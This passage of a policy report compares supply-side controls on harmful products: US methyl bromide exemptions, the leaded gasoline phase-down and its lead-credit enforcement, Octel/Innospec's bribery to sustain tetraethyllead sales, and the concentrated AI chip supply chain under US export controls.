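The government also became stricter, requesting exemptions for seventeen sectors for 2006 but only one for 2017. Tobacco, ginger and golf courses were among the uses that had dropped off EPA's *List of Critical Uses*. For 2016 EPA accepted only Californian strawberries and dry-cured pork. It turned down tomato and strawberry growers in Florida, several groups of Californian growers and the golf course superintendents because it found they had feasible alternatives. Demand was weakening too. In 2014 companies made or imported 442 tonnes for critical uses but sold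 only 356.

The last exemption request was for 2.85 tonnes, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada in 2025. The provincial government did not allow the main substitute fumigants because it feared they would contaminate groundwater. In 2026 no country asked for an exemption. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) estimates that countries have eliminated about 62,000 tonnes of annual use over 30 years. But it also mentions unexplained emissions in China of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year, and surveys that found unreported uses.

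### The use that never had a limit

The treaty has always exempted methyl bromide used for quarantine, which keeps foreign pests out of a country, and for treating goods just before export. These uses have stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than two decades, according to the Ozone Secretariat (2023). Reported production for these uses was 8,935 tonnes in 2024, nearly as much as the entire American exemption for 2005. The amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has stopped falling.

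Some of this may be hard to avoid, because officials sometimes need to kill a particular pest and have no other approved treatment. But the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2025) told governments in Nairobi that about 35 percent is used for pre-shipment treatment, and that most of that has alternatives.

Because methyl bromide remains legal for some purposes, regulators also have to watch where it goes after it leaves the factory. After someone misused the gas in a home in the US Virgin Islands, EPA had to ask every distributor it knew of for sales details. A complete ban on production would have made much of that work unnecessary.

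Because few companies made methyl bromide, governments had a simple way to enforce any limit they chose. The United States took until 2017 to accept a limit of zero for farming, because growers had political support and the exemption rules protected their income. The parties have not set a limit for quarantine and pre-shipment uses, although they could enforce one at the factory too.

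## Leaded gasoline in the United States: four additive makers, many refiners

The United States limited how much lead refiners could put in gasoline but never capped production of the lead additive, tetraethyllead (TEL), even though in the 1970s only four companies made it and more than 150 bought it. By 1988 the country used less than 1 percent as much lead in gasoline as in 1970. The TEL makers fought the limits in court, whereas the leading CFC makers agreed to stop production before the law required it. Leaded gasoline is therefore a better test than CFCs of whether a government can end a product against its makers' wishes.

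### From one seller to four

Much of what is known about the business comes from a case the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against it. Barnes (1981), the judge who first heard the case, wrote in *In the Matter of Ethyl Corporation, et al* that General Motors (GM) and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed Ethyl in 1924 to exploit a patent monopoly on lead antiknock compounds. DuPont manufactured the tetraethyl lead (TEL) at Deepwater, New Jersey. It also owned a third of GM, according to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*.

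Concentrated TEL is extremely poisonous. In October 1924 workers at a Standard refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, went violently insane after making leaded gasoline. *Ethyl lead gas history* counts seven deaths there, ten at a DuPont plant and at least two in Dayton, Ohio. In 1926 the US Public Health Service concluded that diluted TEL posed no immediate threat to the public, and within a few years nearly all gasoline contained lead. The additive had only one seller, but the government saw no need to stop its sale.

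Ethyl also used its patents to license the distributors who sold leaded fuel. The government sued to end this practice and won at the Supreme Court in *Ethyl Gasoline Corp. v. United States* (1940).

Ethyl's monopoly lasted until 1948, when DuPont began selling the compounds itself. Houston Chemical entered in 1961, and PPG Industries bought it two years later. Nalco Chemical followed in about 1964 with tetramethyllead, a similar compound that refiners usually mixed with TEL. GM and Standard had sold Ethyl to the Albemarle Paper Company in 1962. By 1974 the market looked like this:

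| Company | Plants | Share (percent) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Deepwater, New Jersey; Antioch, California | 38.4 | 1,475 |
| Ethyl | Baton Rouge, Louisiana; Pasadena, Texas | 33.5 | 1,122 |
| PPG | Beaumont, Texas | 16.2 | 262 |
| Nalco | Freeport, Texas | 11.8 | 139 |
| **Total** | | **99.9** | **2,998** |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index was therefore almost the same as for American CFCs in 1988. But two of the four makers had entered the market only in the 1960s, so newcomers could enter while demand was growing. Nalco developed its process with Amoco, an oil refiner, which suggests that a large customer could help create a new supplier. PPG competed even though it had to buy its sodium, an essential raw material, from DuPont.

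By the early 1980s, federal limits on lead had shrunk demand for the additives so much that a new maker was unlikely to enter the market, even though neither technology nor capital was a barrier. By discouraging new makers, the limits helped create one of the conditions for enforcing them.

### Profits in a shrinking market

In 1979 the FTC accused the four makers of practices that made it easier to keep their prices alike. They quoted prices that included delivery and gave at least 30 days' notice of increases. DuPont and Ethyl also promised each customer the lowest price they gave anyone, so a discount for one refiner would have to go to all. Barnes, the administrative law judge, ruled against the companies in 1981, and in 1983 the FTC ordered DuPont and Ethyl to change these practices.

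In 1984 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order. The FTC had not claimed that the companies had an agreement, and Ethyl had begun the practices when it had no competitors. Nalco had also made more than 80 percent of its sales below list price. But even the biggest buyers had trouble getting discounts from all four makers. Exxon asked for bids four years in a row, and every maker quoted its list price each time.

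Refiners kept buying lead when its price rose because other ways to raise octane usually cost more and the lead in a gallon of gasoline cost very little. From 1974 to 1979, DuPont and Ethyl earned more than one and a half times the chemical industry's average return on investment, even as their market shrank. This gave them a strong reason to defend lead. It also means that a production cap with free quotas would probably have raised their prices and given them a windfall, as EPA expected for CFCs.

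### Limits on refiners

EPA could have regulated the four makers, because the Clean Air Act let it control or prohibit the manufacture as well as the sale of a fuel additive. The agency instead put the limits on refiners and importers.

EPA wanted to reduce the total amount of lead in gasoline and to protect catalytic converters, which lead would ruin. A cap on TEL would have served only the first aim, because it would not have ensured that any particular pump was free of lead. In January 1973 EPA issued rules to make unleaded gasoline available for cars with converters. It defined unleaded gasoline as fuel with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, a trace that the fuel might pick up from pipes and tanks. New cars with converters had narrow filler openings, too small for the nozzles on leaded pumps.

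The second aim was to protect people's health, especially that of children in cities. In December 1973 EPA limited the average lead content of all the gasoline a refiner made, leaded and unleaded together. The limit was to fall from 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975 to 0.5 grams in 1979. Because this was a pooled average, a refiner could put more lead in its leaded gasoline if it also made a lot of unleaded:

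lead allowed per leaded gallon = pooled limit ÷ leaded share of output

With a limit of 0.5 grams, a refiner whose output was half leaded could use 1 gram in each leaded gallon. If only a fifth was leaded, it could use 2.5 grams.

### The makers in court

The makers had been defending lead for years. Ethyl Corporation's *Evaluation of Use vs. Non-Use of TEL in Gasoline* (1965) called lead antiknocks "an essential ingredient in gasoline" and argued that they conserved natural resources. Lead did save oil, because refiners need more crude to reach the same octane without it, but this did not address the concern about health.

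All four makers and the refiners' trade association sued EPA over the December 1973 rule. The law allowed EPA to regulate additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health", and the parties disagreed about how much proof this required. A three-judge panel initially struck the rule down. Judge Wright dissented because he thought the evidence gave EPA a rational basis for acting (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). EPA suspended enforcement in February 1975.

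The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and upheld the rule in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* in March 1976. It accepted that EPA could act on a significant risk of harm without first proving that gasoline lead had injured particular people. In June, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

The four additive makers could pay for a long legal fight and won a delay of more than a year, but they lost the case. DuPont, the largest American maker of both lead additives and CFCs, was still challenging the lead rule when it published its 1975 promise about CFCs.

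### Small refiners and the stricter rule of 1982

Regulating refiners brought EPA more opponents, including small companies with supporters in Congress. Refineries needed expensive equipment to make high-octane gasoline without lead, and small companies said they could not pay for it right away. In 1977 Congress gave them until October 1982 to meet the limit of 0.5 grams of lead per gallon and let the smallest use up to 2.65 grams. EPA also postponed the limit for large refiners to October 1980.

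In February 1982 EPA asked for comments on relaxing the limit for everyone. After hundreds of replies, many about health, it concluded that lead in gasoline was still a serious problem and tightened the rule instead. From November 1982 large refiners could use no more than 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline, however much unleaded they made. Small refiners had to meet the same limit from July 1983.

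At first the new limit allowed about as much lead as the old pooled limit, because slightly less than half of all gasoline was leaded. The difference would grow as older cars wore out. EPA expected refiners to use 16.2 billion grams of lead in 1990, compared with 38.8 billion under the pooled limit.

Thirteen small refiners challenged the rule, but Texaco, Gulf, Sun and Exxon supported EPA. The large companies had been meeting a stricter limit than their small competitors, so they stood to gain from a uniform limit. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1983), the court upheld the 1.10-gram limit but struck down a temporary limit of 1.90 grams for small refiners, because EPA had given too little notice of it.

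The main limits from 1980 were:

| Start | Grams of lead per gallon | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| October 1980 | 0.5 | Average of all gasoline, large refiners |
| November 1982 | 1.10 | Leaded gasoline, large refiners |
| July 1983 | 1.10 | Leaded gasoline, all refiners |
| July 1985 | 0.50 | Leaded gasoline, all refiners |
| January 1986 | 0.10 | Leaded gasoline, all refiners |
| January 1996 | Ban | Gasoline for road vehicles |

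EPA (1985) predicted that the cut to 0.10 grams per gallon would prevent harm to the health of 172,000 children in 1986. It estimated the benefits through 1992 at $49 billion and the cost to refiners at $3.5 billion. Most of the estimated benefit came from less heart disease and stroke in adults with high blood pressure, and the estimate assumed that nobody put leaded fuel in a car designed for unleaded. EPA did not ban lead immediately because some older engines needed a little to protect their valves. According to GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), vehicle studies found that these engines needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams per gallon.

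### How refiners traded and saved lead credits

The 1982 rule let refiners average their lead use with one another, so one could exceed the limit if another stayed far enough below it. In 1985 EPA also let refiners save unused lead rights, a practice known as banking. They could use or sell rights earned that year until the end of 1987.

Suppose refiner A made 100,000 gallons of leaded gasoline in the spring of 1985, when the limit was 1.10 grams of lead per gallon. It could use 110,000 grams. If it used only 100,000, it could bank the other 10,000.

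Refiner B was still installing new equipment in early 1986, when the limit was 0.10 grams per gallon. It could use only 5,000 grams of lead in 50,000 gallons of leaded gasoline. If it bought A's 10,000 grams, it could use 15,000, or 0.30 grams per gallon. The two companies together would use 115,000 grams, the same total the limits allowed without banking. If it had cost A $100 to use less lead and the extra lead saved B $400, any price between those amounts would leave both better off.

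Refiners used the system heavily and had about 9 billion grams in the bank by the end of September 1985. EPA expected banking to save them $226 million in all. Banking also delayed some of the benefit, because refiners could legally exceed the new limit by using their banked rights. In the first quarter of 1986, leaded gasoline averaged more than 0.2 grams of lead per gallon, over twice that limit.

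### Checking the refiners' figures

Banking also made the rules harder to enforce. The number of companies reporting to EPA rose from about 400 in December 1984 to about 900 in June 1985. Many were blenders, which added substances such as alcohol to gasoline to increase its volume. Since the limit was an average per gallon, a blender could earn lead rights by diluting leaded gasoline.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the program in *Vehicle Emissions* (1986). EPA had one person checking reports by hand and two part-time workers entering and processing the data. GAO sampled 374 of the 724 reports for the second quarter of 1985 and found errors in 132 (35 percent). Blenders had filed almost half of the faulty reports. For the first quarter, 22 refineries reported buying about 70 million grams of rights that no seller had reported selling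 to them.

Most of the errors were harmless. If EPA had missed every error in the sample, the result would have been about 5 million grams of excess rights, compared with the 5 billion grams refiners banked that quarter. False figures were a greater danger, because a report could add up and still be untrue. EPA had no requirement to verify the two most important numbers, the gallons of leaded gasoline produced and the grams of lead used.

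At one refinery, employees overstated production for four quarters in 1983 and 1984, and the refinery used about 300 million grams more lead than allowed. The company discovered and reported the fraud. By June 1986, EPA had found 25 possible violations of the banking rules but had not acted on them because it had not yet decided on an enforcement policy. Its staff had been busy with other work, including cases of leaded fuel in cars meant for unleaded.

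The small number of additive makers did help in checking refineries' reports. EPA required the makers to report how much lead they shipped to refineries, and GAO compared these figures with the purchases reported by 128 refineries. The figures agreed for 80 refineries, while 37 had reported buying more than the makers said they had sold, and 11 had reported buying less. Only those 11 might have been hiding lead, and EPA officials said that such differences often arose because buyers and sellers recorded a shipment in different quarters.

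It is less clear how often EPA made this comparison itself. In 1986 GAO found no requirement that EPA do so, and EPA was still developing a method for auditing refiners. By the time of EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives for Highway Use* (1996), the agency was using the makers' reports to verify refiners' figures. The makers probably had to report by 1985 at the latest, but EPA seems to have begun using the reports systematically only after GAO's audit.

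Makers' sales records could expose a refiner that hid some of its lead, but not one that invented gallons of gasoline, because that refiner had bought exactly the lead it reported. The 300-million-gram fraud was of the second kind. The Department of Energy collected production figures that could have helped, but it refused to give EPA data on individual refineries because they were confidential. GAO found that EPA's figures for 146 of 160 refineries were no more than 10 percent higher than the department's.

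In 1996 EPA credited "aggressive enforcement" for part of the program's success. The agency was more candid in *Fuel and Fuel Additives (Renewal)* (2011), which called the program "very difficult to enforce", partly because refiners had to submit summaries but were not expressly required to keep detailed records. It said that audits had been essential and that the additive makers' sales records had helped. EPA was arguing to keep a later fuel program's record-keeping rules, so it had some reason to stress the difficulties, but GAO had found much the same 25 years earlier.

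A limit on the makers would have been easier to check. The four companies had six main plants and shipped nearly all of their additive in railway tank cars that could carry nothing else. Refiners kept only about ten days' supply, so a cut in shipments would have affected them almost at once. EPA would still have needed separate rules for unleaded fuel, imported leaded gasoline and exported additive. A cap would also have let the four companies decide which refiners got the remaining lead, at a time when the FTC was accusing them of weakening competition.

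### Catalytic converters and the last leaded cars

Sales of lead additives fell from more than a billion pounds in 1974 to about 400 million in 1980, well before the sharp cuts of 1985 and 1986. Catalytic converters were a large part of the reason. Almost all new cars from 1975 needed unleaded gasoline, so demand for lead shrank each year as older cars were scrapped. The early limits on lead also contributed, but the sales figures alone don't show how much of the decline was due to each.

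EPA's 1982 projections help show how the limits and the changing cars worked together. They imply that leaded gasoline would fall from about 45 percent of gasoline sales in 1982 to 19 percent in 1990. The projected 38.8 billion grams of lead under the pooled limit implies total sales of 77.6 billion gallons in 1990, and the projected 16.2 billion grams at 1.10 grams per leaded gallon implies 14.7 billion gallons of leaded gasoline.

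The whole expected saving of 58 percent therefore came from older cars going out of use. The pooled limit would have let refiners cancel it out by putting more lead in each remaining leaded gallon, up to about 2.6 grams, but the 1982 rule prevented that. With the later limit of 0.10 grams per gallon, the same 14.7 billion gallons would contain about 1.5 billion grams, a further cut of 91 percent. The limits were responsible for most of the later decline, but converters made them much easier to accept, because refiners already had to produce large amounts of unleaded gasoline and fewer drivers needed lead every year.

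The converter rules also reached millions of drivers through a much smaller number of car makers. GM, which had helped found Ethyl, began building cars for unleaded gasoline about ten years after it sold its share. The narrow filler openings on cars with converters steered drivers to unleaded without the need for licences or inspections, although some drivers still found ways to put in leaded.

In 1990 Congress banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles from the start of 1996. By then leaded fuel made up less than 1 percent of gasoline sold in cities, and most of the remaining leaded fuel went to rural areas. EPA asked the refiners that had made leaded gasoline in 1995 and found that all but one had already stopped. The remaining refiner made it only for uses the ban did not cover.

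Aircraft, racing cars, boats and farm machinery could still use leaded fuel. In 1998 small aircraft burned about 295 million gallons of it, containing 1.39 million pounds of TEL, according to the Great Lakes Binational Toxics Strategy's *Draft Report on Alkyl-lead* (1999).

The ban did not require anyone to stop making TEL. PPG had left the business by 1983, as its sales and profits fell. According to the FTC, Ethyl agreed to stop production in a deal with its British competitor Octel between October 1993 and March 1994. The FTC later challenged parts of the deal as a threat to competition.

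## Octel and the last countries to sell leaded gasoline

As rich countries gave up leaded gasoline, most makers of tetraethyllead (TEL) closed or sold their plants, until the British company Octel made about 80 percent of the world's supply. Octel changed its name to Innospec in 2006, reported its last sales of TEL for cars in 2019 and closed that business in June 2020. Drivers in Algeria could buy leaded gasoline until 2021. With one dominant maker, a known factory in England and few likely newcomers, TEL should have been one of the easiest products in the world to stop at the source. American and British authorities acted against the company over competition and bribery, but leaded gasoline disappeared because refineries and importing countries gave it up.

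### From several makers to one

Until 1994, Octel and the American company Ethyl were the world's two largest makers of TEL. That March, Ethyl closed its only remaining TEL plant, in Sarnia, Canada, and began reselling Octel's TEL instead. The deal gave Ethyl little reason to compete, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Orders to Aid Public Comment* (1998). Ethyl could buy no more than a fixed share of Octel's capacity, and Octel could shrink that capacity whenever it liked. Ethyl's purchase price also rose when Octel charged refiners more. The FTC made the companies drop these terms for American sales, but decided that ordering Ethyl to reopen Sarnia was impractical.

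Great Lakes Chemical owned Octel at the time, so the only two American makers of methyl bromide, Great Lakes and Ethyl, had also owned the world's two largest TEL businesses.

In June 1999 Octel agreed to pay about $100 million for Oboadler, one of the two other makers still in business. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index was already between 6,600 and 6,800. If Oboadler and the third maker each had 10 percent of the market, the purchase would have raised it sharply:

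before: 80² + 10² + 10² = 6,600

after: 90² + 10² = 8,200

The barriers to entry listed by the Federal Trade Commission reinforced one another. A new maker could not recover most of what it spent on a plant if the business failed, and in a shrinking market it would have only a few years to earn that money back before it had to pay to clean up the site. Innospec, for example, had set aside $58.5 million for clean-up at the end of 2020, mostly for Ellesmere Port in England, where it made TEL, according to O'Brien's *TEL-related extracts from Innospec Quarterly Report*.

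Octel, by contrast, had already paid for its plant and could probably put off some of the clean-up by staying open. The same barriers would have helped any government that wanted to close the plant, since few companies would have built another.

The FTC, however, was trying to protect buyers. It let Octel buy Oboadler on condition that Octel sell unlimited amounts of TEL to Allchem, Oboadler's American distributor, for fifteen years. Octel could end the arrangement after ten years, but only if it had stopped making lead additives altogether. The FTC's *The Associated Octel Company Limited; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (1999) adds that the agency would probably reject any deal that paid Allchem to give up its right to resell TEL. The order covered only the United States, where the remaining buyers used TEL in aircraft and racing fuel, so it did not keep leaded gasoline on sale elsewhere.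 But it shows how competition policy can work against a phase-out, because the FTC wanted lead additives to be plentiful and low-priced.

### Selling to the remaining refineries

As other makers of TEL left the market, Octel could keep its prices high without finding new customers, even while it sold less. A refinery that lacked the equipment to make high-octane gasoline had to keep buying TEL or pay for an expensive conversion, and the FTC knew of no substitute that buyers would switch to if the price rose slightly.

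The company was open about this strategy, writing in its annual report for 2007 that it would manage the fall in TEL sales for cars "to maximize the cash flow through the decline". O'Brien and Gethin-Damon (2011), who worked for the LEAD Group, an Australian organisation that campaigned against Innospec, quote the report in *Chronology of Leaded Gasoline / Leaded Petrol History*.

The new name, adopted in January 2006, was part of the same plan. Chief executive Paul Jennings explained that people associated "Octel" with lead, "a declining product". About two-thirds of the company's $528 million in annual sales now came from other chemicals, leaving roughly $176 million from lead.

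### Bribes in Indonesia and Iraq

Some of those sales depended on bribery. In Indonesia and Iraq the state owned the refineries, so a small number of officials decided whether the country kept buying lead. The SEC (2010), the US regulator of listed companies, accused Innospec of bribing such officials from 2000 to 2007. Its complaint gives these figures:

| Sales | Bribes paid | Revenue | Profit | Profit as share of revenue |
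|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, UN Oil for Food Program, 2000–2003 | $1.9 million | $45.8 million | $23.1 million | 50% |
| Iraq, 2004–2007 | $1.6 million | $82.3 million | $15.4 million | 19% |
| Indonesia, 2000–2005 | $2.9 million | $48.6 million | $21.5 million | 44% |
| **Total** | **$6.3 million** | **$176.7 million** | **$60.1 million** | **34%** |

Innospec promised another $2.9 million. The bribes were small beside the profits, which helps explain why managers kept approving them.

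In Indonesia, Innospec agreed to pay a senior official $40 a tonne on TEL orders above 4,000 tonnes and $50 a tonne on orders above 5,000. It also sent $700,000 to a Swiss bank account in 2000 and 2001 in return for all the TEL business of Pertamina, the state oil company. In January 2005 it agreed to pay $300,000 to secure one order of 446 tonnes, on which it made a profit of $1.9 million.

Other money went towards delaying the switch to unleaded fuel. In May 2004 an employee of Innospec's Indonesian agent wrote that the agent was trying to stop a switch planned for January 2005, and might need extra money for "Lead Defense activities". Rob de Jong, who led the United Nations campaign against leaded fuel, thought large orders were also meant to slow a switch, by leaving refineries with stockpiles that gave them a reason to keep selling leaded gasoline (Lobet, 2021, *Finally, the end of leaded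 gas*).

It is hard to say how long the bribes delayed the switch to unleaded gasoline. A British judge, Goymer, found in 2014 that Indonesia's delay was "a direct consequence" of the company's actions, but did not estimate its length. Indonesia switched during 2005, so the campaign against the January date delayed it by less than a year. Payments since 2000 may also have delayed earlier plans. The total paid in bribes is disputed too. The Independent's *British chemical firm Innospec fined for Indonesia bribes* put the corrupt payments in Indonesia at more than $8.5 million, nearly three times the SEC's figure. Goymer thought nobody could calculate the exact amount, because some of the money paid to agents was for legitimate work.

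In Iraq, the bribery began under the Oil for Food Program, which let the country sell oil under sanctions and spend the proceeds on humanitarian and other essential supplies. Iraqi ministries demanded secret kickbacks of 10 percent from suppliers. Alcor, a Swiss subsidiary that Innospec had acquired with Oboadler, raised its prices by 10 percent, so the program's UN account paid for the bribes. Iraqi officials had not yet collected on the last two contracts when the American-led invasion began, and Alcor kept the extra 10 percent on those.

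Innospec also paid to keep a competing product out of Iraq. In 2006 Iraq tested MMT, another additive that raises octane. Innospec gave its agent $155,000 to make sure the test failed, and the agent later reported success "against all odds". The SEC believed the sabotage had worked. *Supersize me* (2014), an article on a website run by the lawyers Barry Vitou and Richard Kovalevsky, reports that Goymer said only that the people who approved the payments had intended the test to fail.

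### The penalties

Innospec pleaded guilty in both countries in March 2010. In the United States it admitted bribery, false record-keeping, wire fraud and conspiracy, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. In Britain its subsidiary admitted bribing Indonesian officials. The company agreed to pay $40.2 million:

| Authority | Amount |
|---|---|
| US Department of Justice | $14.1 million |
| UK Serious Fraud Office | $12.7 million |
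| SEC | $11.2 million |
| US Treasury, for unrelated dealings with Cuba | $2.2 million |

This was about two-thirds of the profit from the contracts in the SEC's case. Innospec had also spent more than $32 million investigating itself and cooperating with the authorities, so the affair probably cost it more than it had earned from those contracts.

Prosecutors thought the penalties might have exceeded $400 million in the United States and $150 million in Britain, according to FCPA Professor's *Lord Justice Thomas's Innospec Sentencing Remarks* (2010). They settled for less because Innospec could not pay that much and they did not want to put it out of business. Lord Justice Thomas, the British judge, called Britain's share "wholly inadequate" but reluctantly accepted it.

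The authorities therefore could have bankrupted the dominant maker of TEL but chose not to. The company had confessed and cooperated, most of its products had nothing to do with lead, and its employees would have lost their jobs. Bankruptcy might not have ended production anyway, because a buyer could have taken over the plant. Requiring Innospec to stop selling TEL for cars would have been more targeted. According to the SEC (2010), the settlement instead required better controls against bribery and three years of supervision by an independent monitor.

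Four former executives later received criminal sentences. In 2014 the court sentenced Dennis Kerrison, chief executive until 2005, to four years in prison, later reduced to three, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd*. His successor, Jennings, received two years. The SEC's *Paul W. Jennings* alleges that Jennings began approving bribes in 2004, while he was still finance chief. A third executive received 18 months, and a fourth received a suspended sentence.

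### Persuading the buyers

Meanwhile, Innospec was losing customers because of a campaign aimed at governments and refineries in importing countries. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), 117 countries, including all those in Africa, still used leaded gasoline in 2002. That year governments, oil companies and environmental groups founded the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, which UNEP led.

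The partnership began with countries that imported all their gasoline, because they could switch by ordering a different fuel. Kenya had a refinery and would have to invest in it to make unleaded gasoline. De Jong's team instead went to Rwanda, Burundi, Uganda and Tanzania and pointed out that they could just as easily buy unleaded. Those countries, which were the refinery's export market, then told Kenya that they would buy elsewhere unless it supplied unleaded gasoline.

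Oil engineers in the partnership also worked out technical changes to suit individual African refineries. Many drivers believed that unleaded gasoline would ruin older engines, so the partnership published a study to show that it wouldn't. The partnership also paid for tests in Ghana and Kenya that found dangerous levels of lead in children's blood. At meetings it displayed a map with leaded countries in red and unleaded ones in blue, and ministers asked why their countries had not yet turned blue.

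By 2006 all of sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using leaded gasoline. The LEAD Group counted 67 countries worldwide that still sold it in October 2005 and only six possible sellers in June 2011: Afghanistan, Algeria, Iraq, Myanmar, North Korea and Yemen. UNEP credits the partnership with helping 86 countries phase out leaded gasoline. UNEP may be overstating its own campaign's role, since 25 African governments had agreed to a phase-out in the Dakar Declaration before the partnership formed. But the Kenyan case is good evidence that pressure from buyers could get a refinery to stop making leaded gasoline.

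The last few countries took much longer, and the partnership missed its target of finishing by the end of 2008 by more than twelve years. UNEP says it met stiff resistance from Innospec in some of these countries. War and isolation may also have slowed the switch in several of them. A state refinery that supplied only its own country also had no foreign customers who could threaten to leave.

### Algeria and the end of Innospec's sales for cars

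Innospec repeatedly postponed the end of its TEL sales for cars. In 2009 it expected to stop in 2012, but it later set another date and blamed the delay on countries that had been slow to convert. AVweb's *Avgas Safe* quotes a statement in which the company said the timing was "designed around the conversion of these countries to unleaded gasoline".

By the end there was little left to sell:

| Year | Innospec's sales of TEL for cars | Gross profit |
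|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $33.7 million | $12.1 million |
| 2019 | $21.0 million | $1.7 million |
| 2020 | none | –$2.2 million |

These figures include some income from cleaning up old TEL equipment at refineries. Innospec closed the business on 30 June 2020. That September, Algeria announced that its state oil company, Sonatrach, would stop making leaded gasoline. The country spent the next ten months cleaning storage tanks and pipelines, and in July 2021 it confirmed that service stations no longer sold the fuel.

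Innospec and Algeria probably arranged the end of Algeria's leaded gasoline together, or Innospec at least knew it was coming. Innospec stopped supplying TEL before Algeria stopped using it, so the loss of its supplier might have forced Algeria to switch. That is less likely, because Innospec had planned its exit around its customers and the Algerian refinery had a stock of TEL to use up.

### Fuel for small aircraft

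Innospec still makes TEL for aviation gasoline, or avgas, which piston-engine aircraft burn. In its annual report to the SEC, *Form 10-K* (2026), the company says it believes it is the world's only producer of TEL for this use.

In July 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) released a plan for moving to unleaded aviation gasoline, or avgas (dpa-AFX, *FAA Plans To Transition General Aviation Aircraft To Unleaded Gas*, 2026). The target is 2030, a schedule the agency's deputy administrator called aggressive (Ryan, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*, 2026). The plan leaves many decisions to further tests and a second plan (Ryan, *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others*, 2026).

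Unleaded avgas is already on sale, but regulators must approve it for each type of aircraft and engine. European and British regulators have accepted American approvals for one such fuel, Swift 100R, according to Aviation Week's *Swift 100R Unleaded Avgas Approvals Grow In Europe* (2026). Pilots may not buy unleaded avgas even where it is sold alongside leaded. Walsh (2026) reported in *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* that Montgomery-Gibbs airport in San Diego sold more than a million gallons of leaded avgas in two years, even though it had an unleaded alternative.

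Closing one production line in England would end the supply of TEL for nearly everyone, but it would also leave some aircraft without a fuel they can legally use, so the FAA has reason to prepare users first. The same argument was much weaker for cars. Cars with catalytic converters must use unleaded gasoline, and most cars without them can use it too. Yet Innospec's website claimed in 2011 that some countries depended on TEL because their cars lacked converters.

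### Who could have stopped the maker

Britain had the most leverage over Innospec because the factory was there. The United States could have acted against the parent company, which is incorporated in Delaware, and Switzerland could have acted against Alcor. In June 2011 the LEAD Group wrote to the leaders of all three countries. It asked Britain to ban exports of TEL for road fuel, and asked the other two to make the companies stop supplying it and buy back unused stocks. By December neither Britain nor the United States had replied. Switzerland passed the letter to its contact point for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes guidelines for multinational companies.

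The group also asked Australia to ban exports of lead for making TEL. The government replied that its trade agreements did not allow this. A ban would probably have achieved little, since Innospec bought its lead through another company and could have looked for a different source.

In August 2011 the LEAD Group complained to the OECD contact points in Australia, Britain, Switzerland and the United States, asking that Innospec end sales for cars within six weeks. The American contact point found that the complaint deserved further consideration and offered to mediate, but Innospec declined. The contact point could not compel it to take part, and in February 2012 it closed the case with a statement that encouraged both sides to keep looking for a way to talk, according to the OECD's *Lead Education and Abatement Design (LEAD) Group & Innospec*. The UN partnership was not talking to Innospec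 either, and had refused to invite the company to its October 2011 meeting because of the bribery.

Britain banned leaded gasoline at home in 2000. Innospec was still supplying TEL to Algeria in 2017, when Greenpeace asked Britain to ban exports too, according to Pollution Solutions' *Where is Leaded Petrol Legal?* (2017). The sales continued for about two more years.

A British ban would have worked only if no other maker could fill the gap, and there is some evidence of another maker in China. *The Pertamina Bribery Case* (Movanet, 2010) quotes a Serious Fraud Office document about a rival agent who was apparently marketing "Chinese-sourced TEL" to Pertamina. Innospec's agents asked for money to bribe this rival. In 1999 the FTC had counted only three makers worldwide and named two. The Chinese supplier could have been the third, a maker the FTC had missed, one that started later, or a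 trader reselling someone else's product. Innospec's claim to be the only producer covers aviation fuel, so it does not rule out another maker of TEL for cars.

Still, the Chinese supply was probably small. Innospec earned 44 percent on its Indonesian contracts, which would have been difficult if Pertamina had a large and cheaper alternative, though the bribes may have helped keep one out. A British export ban in the early 2000s would have put far more pressure on refineries than a map or a blood test, and might have forced some to switch years earlier. It might also have caused fuel shortages or given Chinese makers a reason to expand. Britain could have reduced the risk of shortages by announcing the ban's start date several years ahead, as governments did for CFCs.

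## AI chips: who makes them and what export controls have achieved

The United States has restricted the sale of AI chips to China since October 2022, whereas Britain never used its power over the factory that supplied most of the world's TEL. Several stages of AI chip production involve fewer companies than ever made CFCs, and nobody could copy the factories in secret. Yet large numbers of restricted chips seem to have reached China, and Chinese companies have legally rented others in foreign data centres.

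Part of the reason is that the American rules restrict who can buy chips rather than how many are made. EPA's quota capped total CFC output, so it hardly mattered who bought the chemicals. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, can sell as many chips as it likes to most of the world, so officials have to know where each chip goes after it leaves the factory.

### From lithography machine to data centre

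An AI chip starts as a disc of silicon. A lithography machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto the disc, one layer at a time. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it.

TSMC, in Taiwan, turns these patterns into nearly all of the world's most advanced processors. It is a foundry, meaning that it makes chips for other companies, such as Nvidia, which designs chips but has no factories. TSMC also dominates the packaging step, which joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. This memory supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Other manufacturers build the finished chips into servers, which cloud companies and AI developers install in data centres.

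Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe the companies at the early stages of this chain. For the Chinese market, Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, gives the shares of AI servers by chip maker. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) follows from these figures:

| Stage or market | Companies | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100 percent | 10,000 |
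| Advanced processors | TSMC, almost all | above 8,100, if TSMC has more than 90 percent |
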